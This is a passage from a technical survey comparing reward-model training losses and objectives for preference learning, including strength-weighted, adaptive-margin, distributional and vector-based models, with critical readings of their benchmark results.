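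Liu and colleagues report one score per loss, without repeated runs. They give one learning rate for this backbone, mention no separate tuning for each loss, and do not state the margins, temperatures or exponents they used. The top five losses are within half a point of each other, and a poorly chosen margin could easily lower a hinge loss's score by that much. Removing the training prompts that overlapped with RewardBench also moved the Bradley-Terry model's score by half a point. With 2,985 test cases, sampling error on an accuracy near 93% is about half a point too, although testing all the models on the same cases reduces its effect on comparisons.

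The claim in the report's introduction that Bradley-Terry "consistently outperforms alternative approaches" is too strong for the top five losses. The experiment gives good reason to avoid cross-entropy and weaker reason to avoid margin squared error. As its gradient would suggest, the tempered log loss had the best chat score but lost four points on harder chat, where the worse answer often looks better and a model has to reverse a confident initial ranking.

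### Does it help to know how strongly annotators preferred an answer?

A preference label can record how much better one answer is, as well as which one is better. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) tested two ways of using this strength information. Three to five annotators compared each pair and marked one answer as slightly better, better or much better, coded as 1, 2 and 3. The researchers averaged the three most similar ratings, dropped pairs where these still differed widely or averaged out to a tie, and kept 6,766 pairs for training. The backbone was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The paper lists a separate learning rate for each loss, which the Skywork report does not.

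| Loss | RewardBench, starting from the language model | RewardBench, starting from a model trained on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Strength as a margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Strength as a weight | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Using preference strength as a weight in the loss added about a point from both starting points, while using it as a margin added little or nothing. The gradients may explain the difference. Once the score gap on a "much better" pair reaches 3, the gradient still has a magnitude of 0.5 with a margin of 3, compared with 0.14 with a weight of 3. A margin therefore keeps much of the training on obvious pairs the model has already learned. Wang and colleagues also point out that a margin requires the score gap to match the annotators' scale, though there is no particular reason it should.

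INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, the leading open model before Skywork's 2025 release, used much steeper weights. According to *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, INF-ORM's developers had GPT-4o judge each pair and assigned a weight of 1 for slightly better, 3 for better and 10 for much better. They called this number a margin, but it multiplies the loss. If each group held a third of the pairs, the "much better" pairs would account for 71% of the total weight.

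We can't tell whether the weighting caused INF-ORM's success, because its backbone and data also differed from those of competing models. Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared it with four reward models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. INF-ORM had the highest RewardBench score of the five, but it did not come first on any of their tests of safety, moral norms and ethics.

A language model's estimate of preference strength costs less than a person's but may be less useful. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained a Qwen2.5-7B backbone on a cleaned version of Skywork's 80,000 pairs and used GPT-4o to supply a margin for each pair. The RewardBench score rose from 87.4 to 88.2, but the JudgeBench score fell from 66.8 to 66.2.

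Strength weights also change what the score represents when annotators disagree. Suppose 70 people find A slightly better and 30 find B much better. If slight preferences have a weight of 1 and strong ones a weight of 3, A receives 70 points and B receives 90, so the model learns to score B higher. A developer might want this, but the score no longer estimates how many people prefer each answer.

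### Letting the model set its own margin

Fang and colleagues proposed a margin that needs no extra labels. A reward model starts out as a language model, and their version keeps the part that predicts the next word. They use it to compare how likely the model would be to write each answer:

M = log P(chosen answer) − log P(rejected answer)

loss = −log sigmoid(d − M) + α × (loss for predicting the text)

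They call M the act-adaptive margin. The last term, with α = 0.01, preserves the model's ability to write, which M depends on.

At the same gap of 0.8, a pair has a loss of 0.80 and a pull of 0.55 when the language model gives the chosen answer a higher probability, with M at 1. When it gives the rejected answer a higher probability, with M at −1, the loss is 0.15 and the pull is 0.14. Pairs whose labels agree with the language model's probabilities therefore get more weight, which is roughly the opposite of a focal loss. This should reduce the harm from mislabelled pairs, but it also reduces the influence of correct labels that disagree with those probabilities. As written, the formula sums log probabilities over all the words, so a long rejected answer can raise M whatever its quality.

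Fang and colleagues developed the method for role play. They trained two reward models on fewer than 5,000 expert-labelled pairs each, one to judge whether a reply fits what the character knows and one to judge how engaging it is. The table gives the percentage of test pairs on which each version agreed with human annotators:

| Training method | Character knowledge | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 56.5 | 55.1 |
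| Adaptive margin | 65.0 | 61.5 |
| Adaptive margin and text prediction | 68.6 | 66.4 |
| The same, with extra machine-selected pairs | 69.4 | 68.2 |

The paper's headline gain of 13 points includes the effects of the extra pairs and the text-prediction term. The margin alone adds 8.5 points on knowledge and 6.4 on engagement. These gains are still large, but the Bradley-Terry models were close to guessing on characters absent from the training data, with accuracies of 50.8% and 52.0%. With so few pairs, what a language model has already learned about plausible dialogue can help a lot.

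The gain carried over to policies. Before preference training, a 7B policy scored 3.25 on CharacterEval, a role-play benchmark. DPO raised the score to only 3.26 when the pairs were chosen with the Bradley-Terry models, but to 3.58 when they were chosen with the adaptive-margin models.

On Skywork's pairs, the adaptive margin raised the RewardBench score from 87.4 to 90.5 and the JudgeBench score from 66.8 to 68.1. More than half of the RewardBench gain came from reasoning, which rose from 88.0 to 94.8, but the JudgeBench mathematics score fell from 85.7 to 75.0. The baseline also looks weak, because Skywork's own 8B model scored 93.1 on RewardBench after Bradley-Terry training on the same data. That model's Llama backbone may account for much of the difference, but the adaptive margin has not yet outperformed a well-trained Bradley-Terry model on these pairs.

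### Scoring each answer against a fixed target

The remaining losses for pairs don't compare the two answers. Cross-entropy, the worst performer in Skywork's test, gives every chosen answer the target "winner" and every rejected answer the target "loser". With scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the warm reply contributes 0.26 to the loss and the blunt reply 0.91. Training therefore pushes the blunt reply's score toward negative values, even though it was rejected only because the other reply was better. If the same reply had beaten a rude one, its target would have been "winner".

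Sun, Shen and Ton make a theoretical case for classification in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Best-of-N only needs the answers in the correct order, which they call order consistency, so the probabilities need not be accurate. If labelling errors are random and affect fewer than half the labels, they shrink the measured differences between models, but the model that agrees most with the noisy labels is still the most accurate. Developers can therefore use any technique that improves classification accuracy, even one that distorts the probabilities.

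This argument justifies alternatives to Bradley-Terry but gives no reason to prefer them, since Bradley-Terry also learns the right order under random noise. It does not cover systematic errors, such as a preference for longer answers, or the spacing of scores, which affects reinforcement learning. Skywork's cross-entropy result suggests that classifying each answer separately is risky on ordinary preference pairs, where winning depends so much on the other answer. Cross-entropy did have the highest safety score of all eight losses, though, perhaps because a harmful answer is bad whatever it is compared with.

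A fixed target makes more sense when the outcome is a known fact. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MARTI-MARS²*, needed a reward model to choose among computer programs that had all passed a few public tests. They generated many programs, ran them on a fuller set of hidden tests, and recorded r = 1 for a pass and r = 0 for a failure. They then trained an 8B Skywork model from the 2025 release with the squared error

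loss = (sigmoid(score) − r)²

A program with a score of 1.2 has a predicted 77% chance of passing. The loss is 0.05 if it passes and 0.59 if it fails, and it cannot exceed 1. The gradient also shrinks when the model is very confident and wrong, so a program that fails because of a faulty test does limited harm to training.

For comparison, they trained a second copy with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of passing and failing programs for the same problem. The table gives results for programs from the fully trained policies. The first measure is the probability that a random passing program outscores a random failing one. The second is the accuracy of predicting that programs above the median score pass and those below it fail.

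| Reward model | Pass outscores failure | Accuracy at the median |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork model without further training | 73.0% | 66.3% |
| Further training with Bradley-Terry | 66.7% | 61.8% |
| Further training with squared error | 79.3% | 71.6% |

The difference is large, but the measures favour squared error because they mix programs written for different problems. Bradley-Terry training leaves an arbitrary offset in the scores for each problem, so a failing program for one problem can easily outscore a passing program for another. This offset does not affect which program the system picks, because all the candidates address the same problem. The researchers do not report how well each model orders programs within a problem. The squared-error data may also have contained more information, since a problem on which every program failed provides no pairs but still provides examples of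 failure.

Using the squared-error model to choose the final program made little difference. Across five configurations, the share of problems solved changed by between −0.3 and +2.2 percentage points, where one of the 175 problems equals about 0.6 points.

Human ratings are a middle case between facts and comparisons. Annotators for HelpSteer2 had also rated the helpfulness of each answer, so Wang, Bukharin and colleagues could train a model to predict those ratings with squared error. It scored 93.0 on RewardBench, close to the 92.7 for strength-weighted Bradley-Terry. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that squared error won "by a large margin" when a range of base models were trained on the same two sets of labels. The preference set leaves out pairs that annotators could not choose between, so the squared-error models may have had more answers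 to learn from.

Accurate ratings guarantee reasonably accurate comparisons. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that lowering the squared error on individual answers lowers an upper bound on errors in comparing them. The predicted gap between two scores can be wrong by at most the sum of their errors, and the sigmoid that converts this gap into a probability has a slope of at most one quarter. If both scores are typically off by 0.2, the predicted probability is off by at most about 0.1 on average. The reverse does not hold, because a model that scores every answer 5 points too high can rank them perfectly and still have a large squared error.

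Comparisons can also carry information that ratings lack. When two HelpSteer2 answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

### Ranking several answers at once

If annotators rank more than two answers, a listwise loss can use the whole ranking. The standard choice, the Plackett-Luce model, treats a ranking as a series of picks. The probability of the order A, B, C is

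[exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C)))] × [exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C)))]

and the loss is the negative logarithm of this product. Add a third reply to the nervous presenter, with a score of −0.5. If the annotator's ranking matches the scores, the listwise loss is 0.83, while the three separate Bradley-Terry losses add up to 0.88.

The Plackett-Luce listwise loss corrects the double counting that occurs when the Bradley-Terry loss treats the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine answers as independent judgements. With only two answers, the two losses are identical, so switching to the listwise loss changes nothing on a dataset of separate pairs. Even for longer rankings, the Plackett-Luce model implies Bradley-Terry probabilities for every pair. If the model describes the annotators correctly, both losses lead to the same scores given enough data, and the listwise loss's only advantage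 is that it requires fewer rankings.

### Would the gains last as clean data increases?

Losses that protect against labelling errors, such as the tempered log loss, should lose their advantage as labels improve. They respond weakly to labels that contradict the model's predictions, which becomes a disadvantage when more of those labels are correct. They are better suited to the raw public pool, where perhaps 40% of labels contradict the judgement of Skywork's annotators. Even there, they would help only if the contradictions were mostly random, because no loss can separate a consistent bias from a genuine preference.

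The focal loss should benefit from cleaning because it emphasizes hard pairs, which helps only if their labels are right. But it may gain little from Skywork's 26 million pairs. The Stage 2 filter kept an original label only if the human-verified model agreed with it, which probably removed many of the hardest correct pairs. People also disagreed with about 14% of the kept labels in Skywork's sample, and the focal loss would magnify those errors.

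Strength weights help most when data is scarce and slight preferences are noisy. With more clean pairs, the model learns the obvious differences even without the weights, and its remaining errors are on close pairs, which the weights give less influence. If the three preference-strength groups were equal in size, INF-ORM's weights would also reduce the dataset's statistical precision to that of an unweighted one about 59% as large. The one-point gain at 6,766 pairs should therefore shrink with more data and could become a loss, especially on tests such as RM-Bench that depend on small differences.

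Hinge losses and fixed margins should make little difference to rankings at scale, but they would still affect the spacing of scores. That could be an advantage when the margin is based on annotators' strength labels. A "much better" label contains information that a plain preference does not, and a policy trained with reinforcement learning can use the wider gap between scores. RewardBench would not measure this benefit because it counts only which answer scores higher.

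The adaptive margin is the hardest case. Reversing a pair's label also reverses the sign of M, so if M stays fixed, the best score gap is the Bradley-Terry gap plus M, however much data is added. Suppose 70% of people prefer A, but the language model assigns B a higher probability, so that M is −1 for A over B. The Bradley-Terry gap is 0.85, so the best gap is 0.85 − 1 = −0.15, and the reward model learns to rank B first. When nearly everyone agrees, the Bradley-Terry gap is larger than a moderate M, so the ranking does not change. On matters of taste, a margin that helps with 5,000 pairs could leave a permanent bias towards predictable text with 5 million.

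Squared error against known outcomes is most likely to give a lasting gain, because an outcome fixes the absolute level of a score, which no number of same-prompt pairs can do. The gain should persist wherever developers compare scores across prompts or need to estimate the chance that an answer is correct. For choosing among answers to one prompt, squared error and the pairwise loss are meant to produce the same ranking, and the difference between them should shrink as data grows.

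## What can one score per answer not represent, however many pairs there are?

One score per answer cannot represent circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. It also cannot distinguish a population split between two answers from one whose members are each undecided. More pairs do not help with either problem, because the error comes from the form of the model. Researchers have proposed several richer objectives, but models trained with them have mostly scored about the same as plain Bradley-Terry models, or somewhat worse, on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks treat one answer as the winner of almost every comparison, so they hardly test the cases the richer objectives are meant to handle.

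### Sampling error and misspecification

A reward model can be wrong for two reasons. Sampling error arises because a finite set of labels differs by chance from the preferences behind it, and it shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. Misspecification error remains however many labels are collected, because no setting of the model's parameters matches the true preferences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process.

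Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that if A outscores B and B outscores C, A must outscore C. No set of scores can therefore reproduce this cycle. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, Bradley-Terry training matches each answer's predicted number of wins to its actual number. Each answer wins 60% of its comparisons with one rival and 40% with the other, so all three get the same score and the model predicts 50% for every pair.

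| Comparisons of each pair | Typical sampling error in the 60% figure | Error in the Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 points | 10 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 10 points |
| 1 million | 0.05 points | 10 points |

The problem would barely show in the training curve. The average loss settles at 0.693, while a model that predicted the true probabilities would reach 0.673.

A group can produce a cycle even if each person is consistent. If 60% of people divide evenly among the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, and the rest choose at random, the group produces exactly this cycle.

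Suppose that 60% of people always prefer A to B and 40% always prefer B. The Bradley-Terry score gap is 0.41, the same as if everyone were mildly unsure and picked A 60% of the time. A developer could satisfy everyone in the divided population by giving different users different answers, but doing so would help little in the undecided one.

No model, however flexible, can learn this difference from ordinary preference labels. Even if ten people label each pair, the number who choose A follows the same distribution in both populations. To detect the difference, a developer would have to ask the same person more than once, or link each person's labels across similar pairs.

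When people disagree, a single score can also rank two answers in the opposite order to the one most people prefer. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, cite a proof that Bradley-Terry training on labels from people with different unrecorded aims amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average share of wins. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B 60% of the time, but A wins 60% of its comparisons overall and B wins 70%. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to all three pairs therefore ranks B first and predicts that A beats B only 42% of the time. B is arguably the better compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but the result depends on which other answers are in the dataset. Without the comparisons involving C, the model would rank A first.

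Annotators often disagree. Wang and colleagues found that when several people rated the helpfulness of HelpSteer2 answers from 0 to 4, the ratings differed by at least two points for 43% of answers and included both low and high ratings for 24%. In MultiPref, annotators preferred opposite answers in 46% of pairs when judging overall quality, though they agreed fully on harmlessness in 87% of cases. Cycles are harder to count because annotators rarely compare every pair among three answers. Liu and colleagues expect them mainly among near ties, on subjective tasks and between groups of annotators with different standards.

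### Several scores for each answer

The most direct remedy is to predict several ratings for each answer. HelpSteer2's annotators rated answers on five attributes, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and a model can learn to predict all five by minimizing squared error. ArmoRM extends this to 19 attributes, using 569,000 rated examples from several public sources. Most examples have ratings for only some of the attributes, so the loss leaves out the missing ratings. A separate small network, called a gate, then computes a weight for each attribute from the prompt.

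Separate ratings preserve information that a single score loses, such as whether an answer is correct but long-winded. But the developer has to combine them to choose an answer. Once the prompt has fixed the weights, each answer again has one score, which cannot represent a preference cycle. Separate ratings help with a divided population only if the weights also vary between users, for example by giving brevity more weight for people who like short answers.

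ArmoRM adds attribute scores to a plain reward model called FsfairX, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much those scores help. In tests by Liu and colleagues, ArmoRM averaged 67.4 across seven benchmark scores and FsfairX averaged 67.5. ArmoRM scored 5.7 points higher on RewardBench and 3.6 higher on RewardBench 2, but lower on the other five, including 5.6 points lower on RMB.

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* combines ratings with ordinary pairs. One backbone feeds two linear output layers, called heads, and training minimises

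−log sigmoid(s(chosen) − s(rejected)) + (squared error of the predicted ratings)

where s is the output of the preference head. The researchers trained a 2B Gemma model on Skywork's 80,000 pairs, together with HelpSteer2 ratings for examples that also appeared among those pairs. They then optimised a 2B policy on prompts from a different source and judged it with a 7B gold reward model.

The jointly trained model produced higher gold scores than the alternatives, both with PPO and with best-of-N sampling from up to 405 answers. Averaging the outputs of two separately trained models worked less well, and under best-of-N it did worse than the plain Bradley-Terry model. Using only the joint model's preference head worked about as well as averaging both heads, so the ratings seem to help the backbone learn features that transfer better to new prompts. However, the policy still learns from one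 score per answer, so joint training does not remove the misspecification.

The paper also proves that the average predicted rating r(ratings) is at least

c × s − ε

for constants c and ε, and concludes that a high preference score ensures good ratings on the separate attributes. The proof assumes that the backbone's features are bounded, in which case some large enough ε always satisfies the inequality. The guarantee matters in practice only if ε is small, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that.

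### Predicting a distribution of scores

Suppose 60 people rate an answer 4 and 40 people rate it 0. A model trained with squared error should predict 2.4, a rating that nobody gave. Several reward models instead predict how the ratings are spread:

- **URM**, an uncertainty-aware reward model, predicts the mean and variance of a normal distribution. In this example it would predict a mean of 2.4 and a standard deviation of about 2. The spread is a warning that something is unusual, but the distribution peaks where there are no ratings.
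- **QRM** predicts quantiles, the values below which given shares of the ratings fall. Here the 30% quantile is 0 and the 50% quantile is 4, which reveals the two camps.
- **DRM**, the diffusion reward model from Wang, He and colleagues, generates sample ratings, which can form a distribution of any shape.

QRM learns each quantile with a lopsided loss. If q is the prediction for quantile τ and y is the actual rating, the loss is

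τ × (y − q) if y is above q

(1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q

At τ = 0.3, the loss penalises predicting too high more than twice as much as predicting too low by the same amount, so the best prediction lies towards the bottom of the distribution.

DRM freezes the trained backbone of FsfairX and replaces the output layer with a small diffusion network, which turns random numbers into a set of ratings in ten steps. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 samples, and their average can serve as an ordinary score.

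Whether any of these models can represent a cycle depends on whether a developer compares average scores, which cannot form one, or random samples, which sometimes can. Suppose A's samples are 2, 4 and 9, B's are 1, 6 and 8, and C's are 3, 5 and 7. A random sample from A then beats one from B in five cases out of nine, and B beats C and C beats A equally often. Independent normal distributions cannot produce a cycle, because the one with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. Even a flexible distribution for each answer does not show whether the people who rated A highly were the same ones who rated B poorly.

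Wang and colleagues tested DRM against the repeated HelpSteer2 ratings. On average, its predicted distribution for helpfulness was 0.80 rating points away from the human one, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the same overall distribution for every answer. For correctness, that baseline was slightly better on two of three distance measures. DRM's samples formed separate clusters for 63% of the answers that received both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 38% of the answers on which raters roughly agreed. DRM has learned something about where people disagree, but it is far from reliable at identifying those answers. The test did not include URM or QRM.

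The paper's benchmark results favour DRM more than they should. DRM's reported RMB score of 78.0 is in line with its accuracy on pairs, which the paper gives elsewhere as 80.8 for helpfulness and 74.0 for harmlessness. The competing models' RMB scores match Skywork's figures, which also include the harder best-of-N questions. Leaving out RMB changes the order:

| Reward model, 8B | Reported average | Average without RMB |
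|---|---|---|
| URM | 66.1 | 66.1 |
| QRM, second version | 64.1 | 64.7 |
| Earlier Skywork model | 64.8 | 64.5 |
| DRM, trained on ratings | 66.2 | 63.9 |
| FsfairX | 64.3 | 63.1 |
| ArmoRM | 62.3 | 61.9 |

DRM still beats ArmoRM by two points, and this is the fairest comparison in the paper because both have the same starting model and training ratings. URM and QRM score higher than DRM, but they use newer Llama 3.1 backbones, so their lead does not show that their objectives are better.

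The spread of the samples was most useful when the system could decline to choose. On PPE Correctness, discarding the most uncertain 30% of decisions raised accuracy on the rest by an average of 2.8 points. The natural baseline would be to discard decisions where a scalar model's scores are close. When DRM had to choose among 32 answers every time, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each average score raised accuracy only from 57.6% to 57.8%. In a small test of policy training, a Tulu policy scored 74.8 on MT-Bench when trained with DRM and 73.6 when trained with FsfairX.

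### The Gemma-2-27B comparison

Liu and colleagues compared Skywork's plain 27B Gemma model from 2024 with modified models of the same family. QRM and LDL both predict distributions.

| Benchmark | Plain Skywork model | LDL | QRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 94.3 | 95.0 | 94.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 75.3 | 72.5 | 76.7 |
| PPE Preference | 63.6 | 62.4 | 52.3 |
| PPE Correctness | 61.9 | 63.9 | 54.8 |
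| RMB | 69.4 | 67.9 | 53.4 |
| RM-Bench | 67.6 | 71.0 | 65.9 |
| JudgeBench | 66.5 | 64.2 | 57.5 |
| Average | 71.2 | 71.0 | 65.0 |

The plain model has the highest average, but it leads LDL by 0.2 points, less than the 0.7 between two plain Skywork models trained with and without prompts that overlapped with RewardBench. QRM is much further behind on average. It beats the plain model on both versions of RewardBench, so a developer who looked only at those would have chosen it, even though it did worst on the other five benchmarks.

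The training data also differed, at least for QRM. Skywork lists its 80,000 preference pairs as the plain model's training set. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* started from that trained model, trained it further to predict 19 quantiles for each of HelpSteer2's five attributes, and used the 80,000 pairs to train the gate that combines them. Either the new labels or the gate could have caused the drop, so the comparison shows that the whole procedure harmed performance outside RewardBench but doesn't isolate the effect of predicting quantiles.

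Liu and colleagues limit the finding to this series of models, and results for 8B models support their caution. Two plain Skywork models averaged 69.1 and 70.1, URM averaged 69.9, and the first and second versions of QRM averaged 69.5 and 68.2. These differences are too small to establish that predicting a distribution helps or hurts.

### Replacing the score with a vector

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, designed a reward model that can represent cycles. It gives each answer a vector, and a formula turns two vectors into a preference. In the simplest version, each vector has two coordinates, x and y, and the log-odds that people prefer A to B are

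x(A) × y(B) − y(A) × x(B)

Swapping A and B only reverses the sign, so the two probabilities always add up to one. If y is 1 for every answer, the formula reduces to x(A) − x(B), the Bradley-Terry model with x as the score.

If A, B and C are placed at equal angles around a circle with a radius of about 0.68, the formula gives log-odds of 0.41 for A over B, B over C and C over A, which reproduces the 60% cycle. With more coordinates, the model adds up several such terms and can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences among a fixed set of answers.

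A model that takes both answers as input and predicts which is better can also represent cycles. But comparing every pair among 16 answers this way takes 120 passes, and the prediction can depend on which answer comes first. The vector model needs only 16 passes, the same as a Bradley-Terry model, and its prediction doesn't depend on the order of the answers.

Zhang and colleagues tested cyclic preferences on four artificial datasets built from UltraFeedback, in which the deciding attribute changed from pair to pair. In one, honesty beat truthfulness, truthfulness beat helpfulness, and helpfulness beat honesty. The vector model reached 100% accuracy on every dataset, while Bradley-Terry models reached between 50.0% and 62.9%. Zhang and colleagues compare the Bradley-Terry results to random guessing, but a fixed ranking can get two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so its ceiling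 is about 67%. The test pairs also came from the datasets used for training. The experiment confirms that a vector model can fit cycles that a single score cannot, but it doesn't measure how often real preferences form cycles.

The same team trained both kinds of model on Skywork's 80,000 pairs. With a 2B backbone, the vector model averaged 82.3 on RewardBench, compared with 74.9 for the single-score model. With an 8B backbone, the averages were 91.9 and 90.6. Each vector result is the best from four vector sizes. RewardBench labels do not form cycles, so the ability to represent cycles cannot explain the gain directly. The vector model also has more outputs, fixes the length of its vectors and adjusts their scale to the prompt, any of which might make training easier. Skywork's own plain 8B model, trained on the same pairs, scored 93.1, higher than either of the team's 8B models.

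A cycle has no best answer, so a policy needs a different training target. Zhang and colleagues score each answer by its average preference over the policy's own answers. If the policy produces A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, C gets the highest average because it usually beats A, so training makes C more common. A Bradley-Terry model would give all three the same score and leave the policy unchanged.

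They trained Llama policies this way for three rounds and compared their answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that a language model grades. The vector model produced higher win rates than the Bradley-Terry model in every setting, but also longer answers. After adjustment for length, the third-round policies trained with the vector model did worse than those trained with the Bradley-Terry model in all four settings. For example, with 8B reward models and the team's own training method, the raw win rate was 41.5% with vectors and 38.6% with Bradley-Terry scores, while the adjusted rates were 39.0% and 40.4%. The vector-trained policy's answers were 65% longer on average.

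### Ties

The Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for "equally good". *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) revives two statistical models that do, from 1967 and 1970. In the older one, by Rao and Kupper, an answer wins only if it is better by some threshold α:

P(A wins) = sigmoid(d − α)

P(B wins) = sigmoid(−d − α)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

where d is A's score minus B's. With α at 0.5, two answers with equal scores tie 24% of the time and each wins 38%. At a gap of 3, ties fall to 5%. The formula for a win is the same as in the margin loss, but the tied pairs now also contribute to training by pulling the two scores together. The 1970 model, by Davidson, instead makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities.

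Tie labels can help distinguish a divided population from an undecided one, because people with firm opinions rarely call a tie. Neither formula can use this information fully if the tie parameter is the same for all pairs, since the same score gap then always implies the same share of ties. To use it fully, the model would have to predict a separate tie parameter for each prompt.

The main obstacle to modelling ties is a lack of data, because researchers usually drop ties before training. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports benefits from modelling them but acknowledges that it had no human-labelled preference data with ties.

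RewardBench 2 has a category called Ties, made up of questions with several equally good answers. If a user asks for any prime number below 20, a reward model should score 7 and 13 about equally and both well above 15. These are some of the results that Liu and colleagues report:

| Reward model | Preference pairs | RewardBench 2 average | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 26 million | 61.3 | 34.0 |
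| New Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 26 million | 78.2 | 72.9 |
| New Skywork, Llama 1B | 26 million | 64.3 | 43.1 |
| New Skywork, Llama 8B | 26 million | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| First Skywork, Llama 8B | 80,000 | 73.1 | 74.1 |
| Malik and colleagues, Llama 70B | Different data | 76.0 | 88.3 |

The new 8B Llama model has the highest average in the table but trails the 70B model on Ties by seven points. The 70B model also uses the Bradley-Terry loss, so a model that gives each answer one score can still do well on Ties. It needs to give equally good answers similar scores. Larger backbones seem to help a great deal. Among the Qwen models trained on the same 26 million pairs, the Ties score rises from 34.0 at 0.6B to 72.9 at 8B.

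The 70B model differs from Skywork's 8B Llama model in both size and data, so either could explain its lead. In the closer comparison, between the two 8B Llama models, the new pairs and labels raised the Ties score by 7.1 points, less than the 11-point gain in the overall average. The Ties category does not test for cycles or for disagreement between people, so a high score would not mean that a model can handle either.

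### Preferences that depend on the person

A reward model can handle a divided population if the developer adds a description of the person or group to its input, while keeping the Bradley-Terry loss. In the 60/40 example, the model would then learn a large positive gap for one group and a large negative gap for the other. It could also resolve the cycle that arises from three groups with different rankings, since each group's own preferences fit on a single scale.

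This reduces misspecification but increases sampling error. If a developer divides 100,000 pairs evenly among 50 groups, each group has only 2,000 pairs of its own, and the model must learn what the groups have in common from the other groups' pairs. More data helps here in a way that it does not for a single shared score, but only if the dataset records who supplied each label.

Users sometimes state their preferences in the prompt. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models respond to these preferences. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that varied in formality, length, technical detail, objectivity and structure. A language model then rewrote the prompt four times, so that each version suited a different answer. For example, one task asked what "armed robbery" means. A request for a precise legal definition suited a short formal answer, while a request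 from someone preparing a safety workshop for teenagers suited a long casual one. Each prompt also had two paraphrases, to check whether rewording it changed the ranking.

Skywork's new Qwen3 8B model was the most accurate of 24 reward model configurations on pairs, choosing the suitable answer 70.0% of the time. It picked the best of all four answers in 49.2% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing, and ranked the four identically for all three phrasings in 58.0%. Zhou and Li also asked a 235-billion-parameter language model to rank the answers. It was about as accurate, but its rankings were identical across the phrasings in only 16.3% of cases.

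Going from 80,000 training pairs to 26 million raised the score on pairs only from 64.7% for Skywork's first 8B Llama model to 68.0% for its new one, although the new model's average on general benchmarks was more than 15 points higher. URM scored 67.3% without the larger dataset, which is promising for uncertainty-aware training, but again URM's training data differed from the plain model's.

A scalar model's score depends on the prompt as well as the answer, so it could in principle get every RMGAP question right, and misspecification cannot explain these errors. A more likely cause is that most preference datasets contrast a good answer with a worse one, and seldom include the same two answers under prompts that reverse the preference. Language models wrote RMGAP's prompts and answers, and people checked a random 20%, so real users might phrase their wishes less clearly. Real users also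 leave many wishes unstated, and a reward model can take those into account only if it has information about the user.

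## How much depends on the starting model and the training procedure?

The starting model can matter as much as a very large increase in data. Trained on the same 26 million pairs with the same loss, Skywork's reward model averages 85.8 with a Llama-3.1-8B backbone and 79.3 with Qwen3-8B. Stage 2 of Skywork's curation added roughly 1.5 points per doubling of the data. At that rate, closing the gap with data alone would take about 20 times as many pairs. The backbone also affects which values a reward model favours. Batch size and the number of passes seem to matter less. Two recent projects changed the training signal and got promising results, but these are hard to compare with results from ordinary preference training.

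### The same pairs on different backbones

Liu and colleagues used their curated pairs to train reward models built on language models from five families. The table gives each reward model's average across the seven benchmark scores, with the backbone's size in brackets.

| Backbone family | Up to 2B | 2B to 4B | 7B to 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 72.3 (1B) | 77.1 (3B) | 85.8 (8B) |
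| Qwen3 | 75.2 (1.7B) | 77.8 (4B) | 79.3 (8B) |
| Qwen2.5 | n/a | n/a | 75.4 (7B) |
| Gemma 2 | n/a | 74.0 (2B) | 82.8 (9B) |
| Gemma 3 | 76.3 (1B) | 77.1 (4B) | n/a |

Llama's lead appears only at 8B. Llama gains 8.7 points from 3B to 8B, while Qwen3 gains 1.5 from 4B to 8B. Gemma 2 also does well at 9B, so Llama's lead may be due as much to Qwen's weakness at this size as to Llama's strength.

The gap between the two 8B models, Llama and Qwen, varies widely with what is being tested. They score almost the same on the mathematics part of RewardBench 2 (77.6 and 77.0), but Llama leads by 66.2 to 49.1 on the part that tests whether an answer follows precise instructions. Llama also leads by 86.5 to 70.1 in RM-Bench's hardest setting, where the worse answer has the better style.

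Part of the gap could come from the training set-up. All the final runs used the same learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁶, which may suit some backbones better than others. The filter might also have helped Llama. If the reward models that filtered the pairs had a Llama backbone, they would have tended to keep labels that that backbone learns easily. Gemma's 82.8 suggests that the filter does not explain the whole gap. Training both 8B models at several learning rates would be a first check that takes little compute.

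The starting model's training history also matters. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several versions of Llama 8B, including the raw pretrained model and versions already trained to follow instructions. Every instruction-trained version beat the raw one, and Meta's official Instruct version did best. Qwen 7B showed the same pattern. Some specific skills seemed to carry over from the starting model to the reward model.

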